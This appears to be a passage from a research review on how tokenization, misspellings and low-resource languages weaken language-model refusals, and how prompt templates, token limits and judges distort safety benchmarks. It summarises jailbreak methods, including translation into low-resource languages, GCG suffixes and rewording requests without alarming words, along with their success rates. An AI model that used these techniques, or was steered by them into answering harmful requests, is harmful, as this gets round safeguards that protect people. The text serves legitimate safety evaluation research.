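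Existing evidence covers parts of this design. For the top row, Geh and colleagues showed that the split alone can weaken refusals, at least in small open models and with splits chosen for that purpose. Their splits covered the whole request, though, and didn't imitate the fragments a misspelling produces.

The left column is harder to test, because few misspellings of a common word have a token of their own, and those that do may be different words. David and colleagues used a looser control that only keeps the number of tokens the same, with typos that replace a letter with a neighboring one on the keyboard. They measured how far the hidden state at the typo turned away from its original direction, where 0° means no change and 90° means the two directions have nothing in common. The average was between 43° and 56° in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 4.

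So a misspelling can change a model's internal state a great deal without splitting words into more tokens. These typos still replace at least one token with another, so the control holds the number of tokens constant but not their identity. David and colleagues didn't measure refusals separately for these typos.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, measured how far re-splitting and typos each moved the hidden state at the end of a prompt in OLMo-2-7B. For both, as pretraining went on, the average shift stabilized in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models can hardly distinguish a re-split word from a misspelled one. But Jain, Day and Can's prompts were programming tasks, and similar shifts in hidden states needn't have similar effects on refusals.

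Familiarity also seems to matter. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared realistic typos with random ones at the same rates. Models performed better with the realistic typos, and the difference was significant at every rate for reading comprehension and math problems. The suggested reason is that some realistic typos already occur in the training text. If so, a common phonetic spelling might weaken refusals less than an unusual one, even if both split into the same number of tokens. However, the realistic typos may also have split into fewer tokens, so this comparison doesn't fully separate familiarity from tokenization either.

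Another approach is to compare models that process text differently. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a model that combines the bytes of each word before processing the words. Scrambling, replacing or deleting 10% of the characters in each word reduced its accuracy less than that of a model with an ordinary tokenizer. Writing the prompts in capitals, which keeps the spelling but changes the tokens, reduced the ordinary model's accuracy three times as much as the hierarchical model's.

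This suggests that the tokenizer causes some of the damage, but in *TokSuite*, noise in English reduced the byte-based model's accuracy almost as much as the average model's. The hierarchical model also has a different architecture from the ordinary one. Both studies measured accuracy, not refusals.

An experimenter could test the effect of fragmentation directly by restoring the correct spelling of each safety word in Li, Liu and Wu's altered requests, then splitting it into as many pieces as the misspelled version. This is possible because all five models have open weights. If refusals stayed weak, fragmentation would be enough to explain the failures, but if they returned, the unfamiliar spelling must have contributed. Harmless requests containing the same words, altered in the same ways, would show whether the models still understood the words.

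## Weaker refusals in low-resource languages

Translating a request changes its tokens far more than misspelling it does, but it also changes nearly everything else about the request. Researchers have measured how translation affects refusals since 2023, mainly in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Under one common definition, a language is low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages.

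### The 2023 findings

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench into twelve languages with Google Translate. They sent each version to GPT-4, translated the answers back into English and sorted them by hand. The table shows the results for English and six of the twelve languages.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
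|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The study's best-known figure is an attack success rate of 79%. A request counts as successful if its Scots Gaelic, Zulu, Hmong or Guarani version got a harmful answer, so each request had four chances. The same calculation gives 22% for four medium-resource languages and 11% for four high-resource ones, so the extra attempts don't explain the gap between the groups.

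Many of the unclear answers suggest that GPT-4 understood the request poorly. It sometimes only named the language or translated the request into English, and it could interpret a hacking "script" as a script for a play. Among the clear answers, 86% of those in Hmong were harmful, compared with 76% in Zulu. Zulu's higher success rate therefore reflects better comprehension, not a greater willingness to comply.

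In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. In the three low-resource languages, 14.9% of ChatGPT's answers and 10.2% of GPT-4's were unsafe, compared with 4.3% and 3.6% in three high-resource languages and below 1% in English.

The rates behind these averages vary widely. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 28.3% of the requests in Bengali but only 7.9% in Swahili, another low-resource language. Its rate in Vietnamese, which counts as high-resource, was also 7.9%.

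### Where the gap stands now

Small open models still refuse far fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three of these models in 23 languages, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in each language. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

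| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |

In medium-resource languages such as Thai and Hindi, the models still refused an average of 78.9% of harmful requests, so most of the drop occurs in the languages with the least text. The models refused only 9.8% of the harmless requests in low-resource languages.

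*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) found a similar pattern across 18 languages. Llama 3.1's attack success rate rose from about 8% in high-resource languages to nearly 80% in the five with the fewest resources, reaching 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. The judge counted every non-refusal as a success, so these rates include answers in which the model misread the request. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) used the same model and judge with a different set of requests and reported 82.9% for Yoruba.

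*IndicSafe* (2026) reports high refusal rates in Odia, Punjabi, Gujarati and Telugu, including 61.6% for Mistral-7B in Punjabi, whereas some other studies find fewer refusals in low-resource languages. But a refusal rate alone doesn't show whether the model refused the right requests.

An official test of two other open models found a much smaller gap. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise in which government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, the UK and elsewhere tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B in ten languages. Human annotators made the final decision on which answers were acceptable. On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's, and every language stayed within about 10 to 15% of English. In the privacy category, English did worse than some other languages.

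Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of languages and requests. The ten languages included Swahili and Telugu, but not Zulu, Yoruba or Hmong, and the test mixed harmful requests with harmless ones. The models did much worse on jailbreak prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of these prompts.

There is little evidence on the strongest current models. Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview found minimal differences among English, French, Russian, Mandarin, Arabic, Korean and Hindi, but none of these is low-resource. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, still warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training can degrade in other languages, particularly those with fewer resources.

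### Why some languages break into more tokens

A language's fragmentation rate is its average number of tokens per word. These rates are hard to compare across languages because words carry different amounts of meaning and some scripts don't separate words with spaces. In 2023 Petrov and colleagues introduced the tokenization premium, which is the number of tokens in a sentence divided by the number in its English translation, averaged over many sentences. According to *The Tokenizer Tax Across 25 European Languages* (2026), they found that token counts varied by a factor of 2 to 15. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a premium of 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar.

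Byte-pair encoding merges sequences that are common in the tokenizer's training text, so a language that rarely appears there gets few long tokens. The script also matters, because most current tokenizers start from bytes. *Removable and Irreducible* (2026) notes that an English letter takes one byte, while a character in an Indic script takes three. A short sentence and its translation show the effect.

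| | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The water is cold. | पानी ठंडा है। |
| Characters, with spaces | 18 | 13 |
| Bytes | 18 | 35 |

Before any merges, the Hindi sentence has 35 tokens and the English one 18, a ratio of 1.9. If the tokenizer then learns mostly from English, it might give each English word its own token but only merge Hindi bytes into single characters. The English sentence would then have five tokens, including the full stop, and the Hindi sentence would have 13 (counting vowel signs as characters), raising the ratio to 2.6.

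Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, counted tokens in parallel sentences with ChatGPT's tokenizer. Telugu and Georgian needed up to five times as many tokens as languages written in the Latin alphabet. To test whether unequal training text was the only cause, they trained new tokenizers on the same content in many scripts. Some scripts still needed more tokens than others, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) likewise found that larger vocabularies alone don't reduce these differences.

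Scarce text and heavy fragmentation don't always go together. ChatGPT's tokenizer tended to split text in low-resource languages that use the Latin alphabet into fewer tokens than text in better-resourced languages that use other scripts. Researchers can therefore test whether scarce text or fragmentation better predicts weak refusals.

### Re-splitting text in 27 languages

Re-splitting can show how much a model depends on its tokenizer in each language. Ghosh and Jyothi re-split the questions of six benchmarks in 27 languages, leaving the system prompt and special tokens unchanged. The table shows the average relative loss in performance.

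| Model | Random split | Character by character |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Ghosh and Jyothi's results for individual languages suggest that less than half of the loss on science questions persists when the new splits are almost the same length as the canonical one, although they conclude that the loss largely persists. Splits with up to 5% more tokens lowered Qwen's accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 for unrestricted random splits. Longer input may explain the difference, or the shorter splits may have left more of the canonical tokens intact.

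Even with length matched, the drop in accuracy varied by language, from 0.1 points in English to 5.3 in Arabic and 7.8 in Hungarian.

Ghosh and Jyothi also report that more fragmented languages are more sensitive to re-splitting. Their statistical evidence compares questions within a language, using the model

log-odds of a correct answer after re-splitting = a + b × (correct before) + c × (tokens per word)

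where "correct before" is 1 or 0. A negative c means that questions with more tokens per word suffer more from re-splitting. The estimate of c was −1.11 for English, −0.97 for Chinese, −0.15 for Italian and −0.14 for Basque. In English, a question with 0.1 more tokens per word would have about 10% lower odds of a correct answer (e^−0.111 ≈ 0.895).

That result covers questions in only four languages, so it is not evidence about differences between 27 languages. Another of their tests suggests the opposite, since re-splitting hurt performance most in high-resource European languages when they used the models' hidden states to match sentences with their translations. Yoruba was difficult for the models however the text was split.

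Ghosh and Jyothi left nine languages out of the main comparison: Armenian, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu. Qwen's tokenizer already splits text in these languages almost into single characters, which leaves few other ways to split it. A typical Gujarati sentence has about 13 valid tokenizations with Qwen's tokenizer and about 10^60 with Gemma's.

In a separate test on seven of the nine languages, randomly re-splitting the text lowered Qwen's score by an average of 4.2 points and Gemma's by 7.6. Qwen's smaller drop doesn't necessarily mean it handles fragments better, because its new splits differed less from the canonical ones. Re-splitting is therefore least informative in the languages that a tokenizer fragments most.

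Qwen also lost more on two short-answer tasks (16.0% on average) than on four multiple-choice tasks (9.1%), but most of this difference disappears after accounting for guessing. A model can score about 25% on the multiple-choice tasks by guessing, and if only accuracy above that level counts, Qwen's loss on them is about 14%. Zheng and colleagues found the opposite pattern in English, where models kept more of their score when they wrote out an answer.

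Fine-tuning Qwen on varied splits of English questions also improved accuracy in the other languages, but it barely changed the relative loss from re-splitting. None of these experiments measured refusals, so it is still unknown whether varied splits in English safety training would strengthen refusals in other languages.

### Five explanations for weaker refusals

At least five explanations could account for weaker refusals in low-resource languages, and several may be true at once. Each makes a different prediction.

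| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Little safety training in the language | Safety examples in the language restore refusals, while ordinary text in it does not |
| Weak comprehension | The model also misunderstands harmless questions on the same subjects |
| Translation errors | The gap shrinks when fluent speakers translate the requests |
| Poor judges | The gap shrinks when fluent speakers score the answers |
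| Fragmentation | Refusals are weakest in the languages with the most tokens per word, even among languages with similar amounts of training text |

Translation errors probably explain little of the gap in the better-resourced languages. Both 2023 studies tested the same version of GPT-4 in English and five other languages, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

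| Language | Yong and colleagues (Google Translate) | Deng and colleagues (native speakers) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Italian | 0.6% | 2.5% |
| Chinese | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Arabic | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Thai | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 12.7% |

The requests and judges also differed, so some of the agreement could be coincidence. Still, only Thai has a much higher rate with machine translation. Translation errors could matter more in Hmong or Guarani, which Google Translate probably handles less well.

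Judges can make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Nguyen and colleagues compared two judges and showed that one that only looks for refusal phrases can greatly exaggerate the gap. In the joint government test, the automated judge often missed harmful content that followed a warning. It disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Errors that large could hide or create a gap of 10 to 15%. But poor judges can't explain the whole gap, because Yong and colleagues scored answers by hand.

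Comprehension is harder to assess from answers alone. Aziz and colleagues looked inside the models instead. They took the average hidden state for harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, scaled to length 1, is a direction v that points from harmless toward harmful. A request with hidden state h gets the score

s = h · v

In most languages, including low-resource ones, a random harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random harmless one. But harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, so fewer reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Adding a multiple of v to the hidden states restored many of the refusals.

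So the models often detect that a request is harmful but don't refuse it. But the harmful and harmless requests weren't matched pairs, so the direction may partly reflect differences in topic. Ifebi and colleagues used matched pairs, and their probes still detected harmfulness reliably in languages such as Hindi and Turkish, though accuracy fell close to chance in the late layers for Yoruba and Zulu. Weak comprehension may therefore matter most in the languages with the least training text. It should also matter less in newer models. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists capability scores of 87.0% to 98.5% for Yoruba and 96.6% to 99.4% for Hindi.

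Several results suggest that a lack of safety training contributes to weaker refusals. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT on examples in several languages and varied the share that dealt with safety. As that share rose from 0 to 100%, safe answers to harmful requests rose from 82% to 98%, but average accuracy on two general tests fell from 47% to 35%. The tokenizer presumably stayed the same, so fragmentation doesn't prevent a model from learning to refuse. But as with the retraining on misspelled requests, improving refusals through training doesn't show why they were weak.

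They also tested SeaLLM-v2, a model with extra training in Southeast Asian languages. Its unsafe rate was 4.4% in Thai but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili. The extra training improved comprehension as well, since only 1.9% of its Thai answers were irrelevant or incoherent, compared with 59.4% in Bengali.

### The case for fragmentation

*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) proposes that fragmentation interferes with refusals directly. If a model ties its safety concepts only loosely to fragmented words, it may apply what it learned from English less reliably. This is plausible and fits some of the 2023 results. ChatGPT's two highest unsafe rates were in Bengali and Thai, which have their own scripts. Its rates were much lower in Swahili and Javanese, which normally use the Latin alphabet.

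Token fragmentation explains GPT-4's results less well. GPT-4 refused 91.9% of the requests in Hindi and 17.1% in Zulu, but if fragmentation were the main cause of weaker refusals, it should have refused less often in Hindi. Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani all use the Latin alphabet, so they probably break into fewer tokens than Hindi or Bengali. Ahia and colleagues found that most medium-resource Indic languages needed close to five times as many tokens as English, and GPT-4 uses the same tokenizer as the ChatGPT model they studied.

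ChatGPT and GPT-4 share a tokenizer, so they received the same tokens in Deng and colleagues' test, but the unsafe rate in Thai was 18.1% for ChatGPT and 5.1% for GPT-4. Better tokenization therefore can't explain why GPT-4 was safer. Fragmentation could still contribute to unsafe responses, since a stronger model may cope better with the same fragments.

Correlations across languages can't show whether tokenization weakens refusals unless they account for the amount of training text. *The Token Tax* (2025) found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 of its regressions, which covered ten models and five subjects, although the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. It cautions that languages with less training text also tend to have more tokens per word. *IndicSafe* concludes that poor coverage of scripts didn't cause the safety differences it found, but it checked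 the tokenizers of two other language models, IndicBERT and XLM-R, rather than those of the chat models it tested.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) controlled for both fragmentation and a language's share of web text. It measured how strongly a model's internal representation of its assistant role appeared in 30 languages, and how closely that representation resembled the English one. Share of web text predicted both measures after controlling for fragmentation. Fragmentation remained a significant predictor only of the resemblance to English. The study didn't cover refusals, but an evaluator could run the same analysis on them.

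### Tests that could separate the causes

Native speakers could translate the requests and score the answers, which would largely rule out two of the explanations. To check comprehension, the experimenter could ask the model to translate each request into English, then send that translation as a new request. If the model refuses the translation but answers the original, it evidently could understand the request, and the harmful meaning survived translation.

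Fine-tuning two copies of a model on different text in the same language would help separate two possible causes of weaker refusals, poor comprehension and missing safety training. One copy would get harmful requests paired with refusals, and the other would get an equal amount of ordinary text. If only the first copy refused more harmful requests, and it still answered harmless ones, missing safety examples would be the likelier cause. If the second copy also refused more harmful requests, poor comprehension probably contributed.

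To test whether fragmentation weakens refusals, an experimenter could split English requests into as many tokens per word as the low-resource language has. If the model still refused them, a high token count alone couldn't explain the weaker refusals in that language. If it refused less often, the result would be harder to interpret, because the English splits would be unfamiliar to the model, whereas it has at least seen the other language's canonical splits in training.

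## Where tokens distort safety benchmarks

Tokens can distort a safety test even when every request is in correctly spelled English. In a test using a typical AdvBench item, such as a request to write a fake news story, a program wraps the request in a chat template, the model writes an answer up to a length limit, and a judge labels the answer. Tokens can affect the result at each step, and papers often don't report the settings that affect it.

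### The wrapping around the request

The chat template marks the user's turn and may add a system message with general instructions. Many models expect a single start-of-text token before the formatted prompt. A program can omit that token, or add it twice if both the template and the tokenizer supply one, and the prompt may look the same on screen either way.

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the evaluation setup affects the results. It tests Llama-3.1-8B with GCG, an attack that searches for a string to add to a harmful request. The filter in the table is meant to discard strings that no user could send as text. The table gives success rates over many attempts.

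| Template | Other settings | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Strict filter | 85% |
| Meta | Strict filter | 77% |
| Meta | Filter from a common GCG program | 78% |
| Meta | Non-ASCII characters allowed | 73% |
| Meta | Strict filter, weights stored in 8 bits | 71% |
| No system message | Strict filter | 47% |

Omitting the system message made by far the largest difference, but it changes the text as well as the tokens. The eight-point gap between the two templates is less certain. Beyer and colleagues note that safety datasets usually contain 100 to 500 requests. An eight-point gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors with 100 requests and about 3.2 with 500.

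Whitespace is a clearer example of a token-level effect. A model's input should have whitespace tokens in certain positions, such as next to special tokens. In a test on Llama 2, mishandling the whitespace token reduced the GCG attack's success rate by 28%. This error makes the model look safer than it is, and it is hard to notice because software often drops such whitespace when it converts tokens back to text.

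These results are all safety data, and they show changes in absolute scores rather than comparisons between models. But a faulty setup for one model and a correct one for another could change their ranking.

Formatting can change how models rank on capability tests. Many of these tests begin with a few solved examples, separated by a character such as a line break. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 separators on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

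| Model | Lowest score | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7% | 39.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8% | 43.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.5% | 49.7% | 65.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2% | 73.7% | 80.2% |
| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 69.3% | 78.6% |

Su and colleagues could put any of the three smaller models ahead of the other two by changing the separator. But the extreme scores exaggerate the separator's usual effect. GPT-4o's lowest score, which came from separating the examples with question marks, was more than four standard deviations below its average.

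Changing the separator also changes the text, so this is comparison B and doesn't isolate tokenization. When Su and colleagues added a line to the prompt naming the separator, Qwen's average rose from 49.7% to 63.9%. Much of the loss therefore probably came from unclear boundaries between examples, not from the separator's token itself. Requests like those in AdvBench normally come without solved examples, so separators matter less there.

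### Two tokens for the same answer letter

Some multiple-choice tests take the model's answer from its next-token probabilities instead of having it write one. The prompt ends with "Answer:", and the program picks whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. But each letter has two common tokens, one with a space in front and one without. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is token 35 and " D" is token 423.

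The program looks for "D" if the prompt ends with a space and " D" if it ends with the colon. The complete text is "Answer: D" in both cases, so this is a small case of comparison A. The canonical tokenization puts the space and the letter in one token.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) compares the two conventions, both common in published research, on 15 open-weight models. All 15 scored higher on MMLU when the space was part of the letter's token, and the gain was statistically significant for 13. The table shows three of the models.

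| Model | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter's token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% |

Llama 3.1 70B Instruct has the highest score of all 15 models when the space is in the prompt, and Qwen 2.5 72B does when the space is in the letter's token. The two models are almost tied either way, with leads of 0.4 and 0.6 points and a standard error of about 0.3 points on each score. So the placement of the space can change which of two close models ranks first, but it wouldn't move a weak model to the top.

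The effect can be much larger on other tests. Qwen 2.5 72B had the largest reported gap, 11.7 points. The paper's text reports this gap for HellaSwag, a common-sense test, but its full results show it on TruthfulQA (63.3% against 75.0%). TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, so it is the closest the study comes to measuring safety.

When the options had numbers instead of letters, both conventions gave Llama 3.1 8B exactly 62.2%, because its tokenizer separates the space from the digit anyway. When the model reasoned in writing before it answered, the difference shrank to 0.5 points and was no longer significant, so the problem mainly affects tests that read the choice directly from the next token.

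Whether the space before an answer letter belongs to the prompt or to the letter's token also changes how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Mind the Gap* measures this by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap was 7.4 points with the space in the prompt and 1.7 with the space in the letter's token. An evaluator who uses the model's confidence to judge how strongly it prefers a safe option over a harmful one could therefore be misled, although the study doesn't test refusals.

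### How much text fits under a token limit

An evaluation program has to limit the length of a model's answer. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, found that the number of tokens a model generates could change the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge searched for set phrases. Earlier papers had used different limits, so readers couldn't tell whether differences in success rate came from the attacks or the limits. HarmBench sets the limit at 512 tokens.

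A fixed number of tokens isn't a fixed amount of text. The number of words that fit is

words = token limit / tokens per word

A limit of 512 tokens allows about 394 words of English at 1.3 tokens per word, a plausible figure for English, but only 128 words in a language that needs 4 tokens per word. A harmful answer of 300 words would fit within the limit in English but would be cut off after 43% of its length in the other language.

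How much a token limit changes the score depends on the judge. HarmBench counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success, even if the result wouldn't work, so 128 words may be enough. StrongREJECT would probably give a lower score to an answer that stops before the details. With a judge like that, a token limit could hide part of the gap between English and low-resource languages by making harmful answers in the low-resource languages look weaker.

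A token limit can also cut off an answer before it changes course. Some answers open with a refusal and then comply, and others do the reverse. Mazeika and colleagues tested existing judges on answers of the first kind, and many of the judges handled them badly. No judge can get such an answer right if the limit removes the part that complies. Reasoning models can also use up a short limit before they begin to answer.

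Researchers still don't agree on which tokenizer to use when setting length limits. According to Beyer and colleagues, some papers count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test and others use the judge's. Using the judge's tokenizer gives every model the same limit for the same text, which helps when comparing models but not languages, because that tokenizer also splits some languages into more tokens than others.

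Safety tests provide direct evidence that length changes absolute scores and makes attacks hard to rank across papers. The difference between languages follows from the arithmetic, but Mazeika and colleagues didn't measure it.

### Judging an answer by its opening or by set phrases

The quickest way to score the fake news answer is to check how it begins or search it for phrases such as "I cannot". Both methods assume that refusals look alike in every model.

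Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, identified the tokens most closely tied to safe answers in four models. They had the safety-trained version of each model answer harmful requests. At every position in the answer, they compared the probability that this version gave each token with the probability from the base version, which had read the same text. The score of a token v is

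d(v) = average of [p_safe(v) − p_base(v)]

over all positions and answers. A high score means that later training made the token more likely in these answers.

| Model | Ten highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | I, cannot, and, asterisk, your, is, purpose, helpful, fulfill, request |
| Llama-3.1-8B | can, I, 't, that, request, with, fulfill, is, end-of-turn marker, assist |
| Llama-3.2-1B | I, can, 't, request, that, fulfill, assist, with, or, provide |
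| Qwen2.5-7B | I, 'm, comma, or, Such, provide, can, cannot, but, assistant |

The two Llama lists have eight tokens in common, while Gemma's list shares only four with Llama-3.1's. "I" is the only token on all four lists, and it can also begin a compliant answer, such as "I can help with that". A program that looks for Gemma's "cannot" would miss a Llama refusal that uses "can't", which is two tokens. Much of this difference comes from how Gemma and Llama were trained to word their refusals rather than from tokenization.

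Even a list made for the right model would miss many safe answers. When Wang and colleagues prevented Qwen2.5-7B from producing any of its 50 highest-scoring tokens, the attack success rate rose only from 33.5% to 41.5%. More than half of the answers were still safe without any of those tokens.

The opening words of an answer are even less informative in reasoning models. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled answers to harmful requests from two small models derived from DeepSeek-R1. The vast majority began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", including answers in which the model later refused. On StrongREJECT's requests, Llama Guard, a safety classifier, rated 37.4% of one model's answers and 49.2% of the other's as unsafe. A judge that treated "Okay" as agreement would have reported far higher rates.

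The first token influences what follows. When Yang, Yu and colleagues made the models begin with a single safety-related token, such as "Safety", the two rates fell to 4.5% and 20.1%. But an evaluator who reads only the opening still can't know how the answer ends. This was also true of misspelled requests, where fewer than half of the first-token changes from refusal to compliance led to a harmful answer.

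Searching the whole answer for set phrases works better, but it also counts harmless answers as successes. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers that try to provoke harmful output, 14 of which use phrase matching. It then applies eight automated judges to the same 1,040 answers from Llama 2 and Llama 3. One of the researchers had labeled 48 of these answers as successful attacks.

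Phrase matching caught 41 of the 48 successful attacks but also counted 27 other answers as successes, so it would give a success rate of 6.5% instead of 4.6%. In an example from Wan and colleagues, a request for fake news gets an obvious joke about a pizza-powered Tesla, which phrase matching counts as a successful attack.

Phrase matching raised the scores but, like the human labels, put the two models within a point of each other. Two other judges disagreed about which model was safer.

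| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that the human annotator did not count as successful attacks. Of these, 32 matched the phrase list for refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The classifier receives the answer without the request, and it seems to have reacted to the word "bomb" even when the model declined to help. HarmBench's classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, mostly requests for misinformation. The difference it found between the models was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The human labels are also an imperfect standard because they come from one person.

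Language models used as judges in place of a phrase list can still be swayed by phrasing. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. A judge like this may favor a model that apologizes often over one that refuses briefly.

Tokenization is unlikely to explain some differences between judges. Beyer and colleagues compared HarmBench's and StrongREJECT's judges on more than five million answers. The gap between the judges varied by up to 24% depending on the model, even though all four models in that comparison descend from Mistral 7B and presumably share a tokenizer.

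### Test strings that change when saved

Some safety tests reuse strings from an earlier attack, such as those GCG adds to a request. GCG chooses these strings token by token, but researchers often save them as text. When another team loads the file, its tokenizer produces the canonical tokenization, which may differ from the original tokens.

The second team would then be testing a different input without knowing it. If the attack worked less well, the team might conclude that the model had become safer or that the first result was wrong. Lost whitespace can cause the same confusion. Ordinary requests start out as text, so saving them as text doesn't create this problem.

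How much this distorts published results is uncertain. Beyer and colleagues report that two widely used programs, including HarmBench's, often let through strings that no user could send. But in their test on Llama-3.1-8B, a stricter filter lowered the success rate only from 78% to 77%. That result covers one model and one attack. An attack that relied more heavily on such strings would look stronger than it is, which could change how it ranks against others.

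### Alarming words in the requests

The wording of a benchmark's requests can distort its results. Many requests in AdvBench and HarmBench openly state a criminal purpose, with phrases like "steal confidential information" or "without getting caught". *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) argues that people with harmful aims rarely write this way, so a model could score well by reacting to the vocabulary alone.

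To test this, they had a language model reword the requests without the alarming terms and then compared ten models on both versions. The table shows the average attack success rates. (For StrongREJECT, a newer Claude model replaced the one in the other two tests.)

| Benchmark | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9% | 87.5% |
| HarmBench | 10.6% | 79.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5% | 88.1% |

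Rewording also changed the models' ranking. On AdvBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash went from a tie for the lowest rate, at 0%, to the highest, at 95.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.7 went from the seventh-lowest rate to the lowest, at 79.7%. On HarmBench, GPT-4o went from a tie for the lowest rate to the highest.

These effects on both absolute scores and rankings are large, but they can't be attributed to vocabulary alone. The rewording also moved the requests out of their real-world setting, which might itself weaken refusals. To separate the two, an experimenter would have to change the setting while keeping the alarming words, then remove those words while keeping the setting. The scoring rules also differed. A reworded request counted as a success only if the answer was both unsafe and practical, while an original request needed only an unsafe answer. This probably made little difference, since the judge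 rated over 98% of the unsafe answers as practical on average.

AdvBench also contains many near-duplicates. After Golchin and Wetter merged them, 207 of its 520 requests were left. If the full set carries only as much information as 207 independent requests, its standard errors should be about 1.6 times as large as the usual formula gives. Repetition can also magnify tokenization problems. If a tokenizer handles one alarming word badly and that word appears in dozens of requests, the errors all push the score in the same direction instead of averaging out.

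XSTest includes harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as "How do I stab a balloon to make it pop?" A model that refuses this question has probably reacted to the word "stab" and missed the meaning. Requests can be harmful or harmless, with or without alarming words, which gives four combinations.

| | Alarming words | Neutral words |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful purpose | AdvBench, HarmBench | Golchin and Wetter's reworded requests |
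| Harmless purpose | XSTest | Everyday questions |

A model that reacts only to words would refuse everything in the left column and answer everything in the right one. It would get a perfect score if it were tested only on AdvBench.

Yang, Yu and colleagues show how much the lower left cell can matter. They compared ways of making the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model safer. SafePath lowered its rate of unsafe answers on StrongREJECT to 2.6%, and their own method, SafeToken, lowered it to 2.2%. The two methods differed much more on harmless questions. The model's over-refusal score on XSTest rose from 5.2% before any changes to 74.8% with SafePath and 11.6% with SafeToken.

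XSTest is small, and Beyer and colleagues find problems with the larger sets that followed. Some contain few difficult questions, and others include ambiguous ones, such as a request for an email that resembles a phishing attempt, supposedly to learn the warning signs. A model that refuses this request may be following its developer's rules, so the refusal isn't clearly a mistake. Beyer and colleagues prefer the harmless questions in a newer set, CoCoNot, but note that researchers had not yet used them to test defenses.

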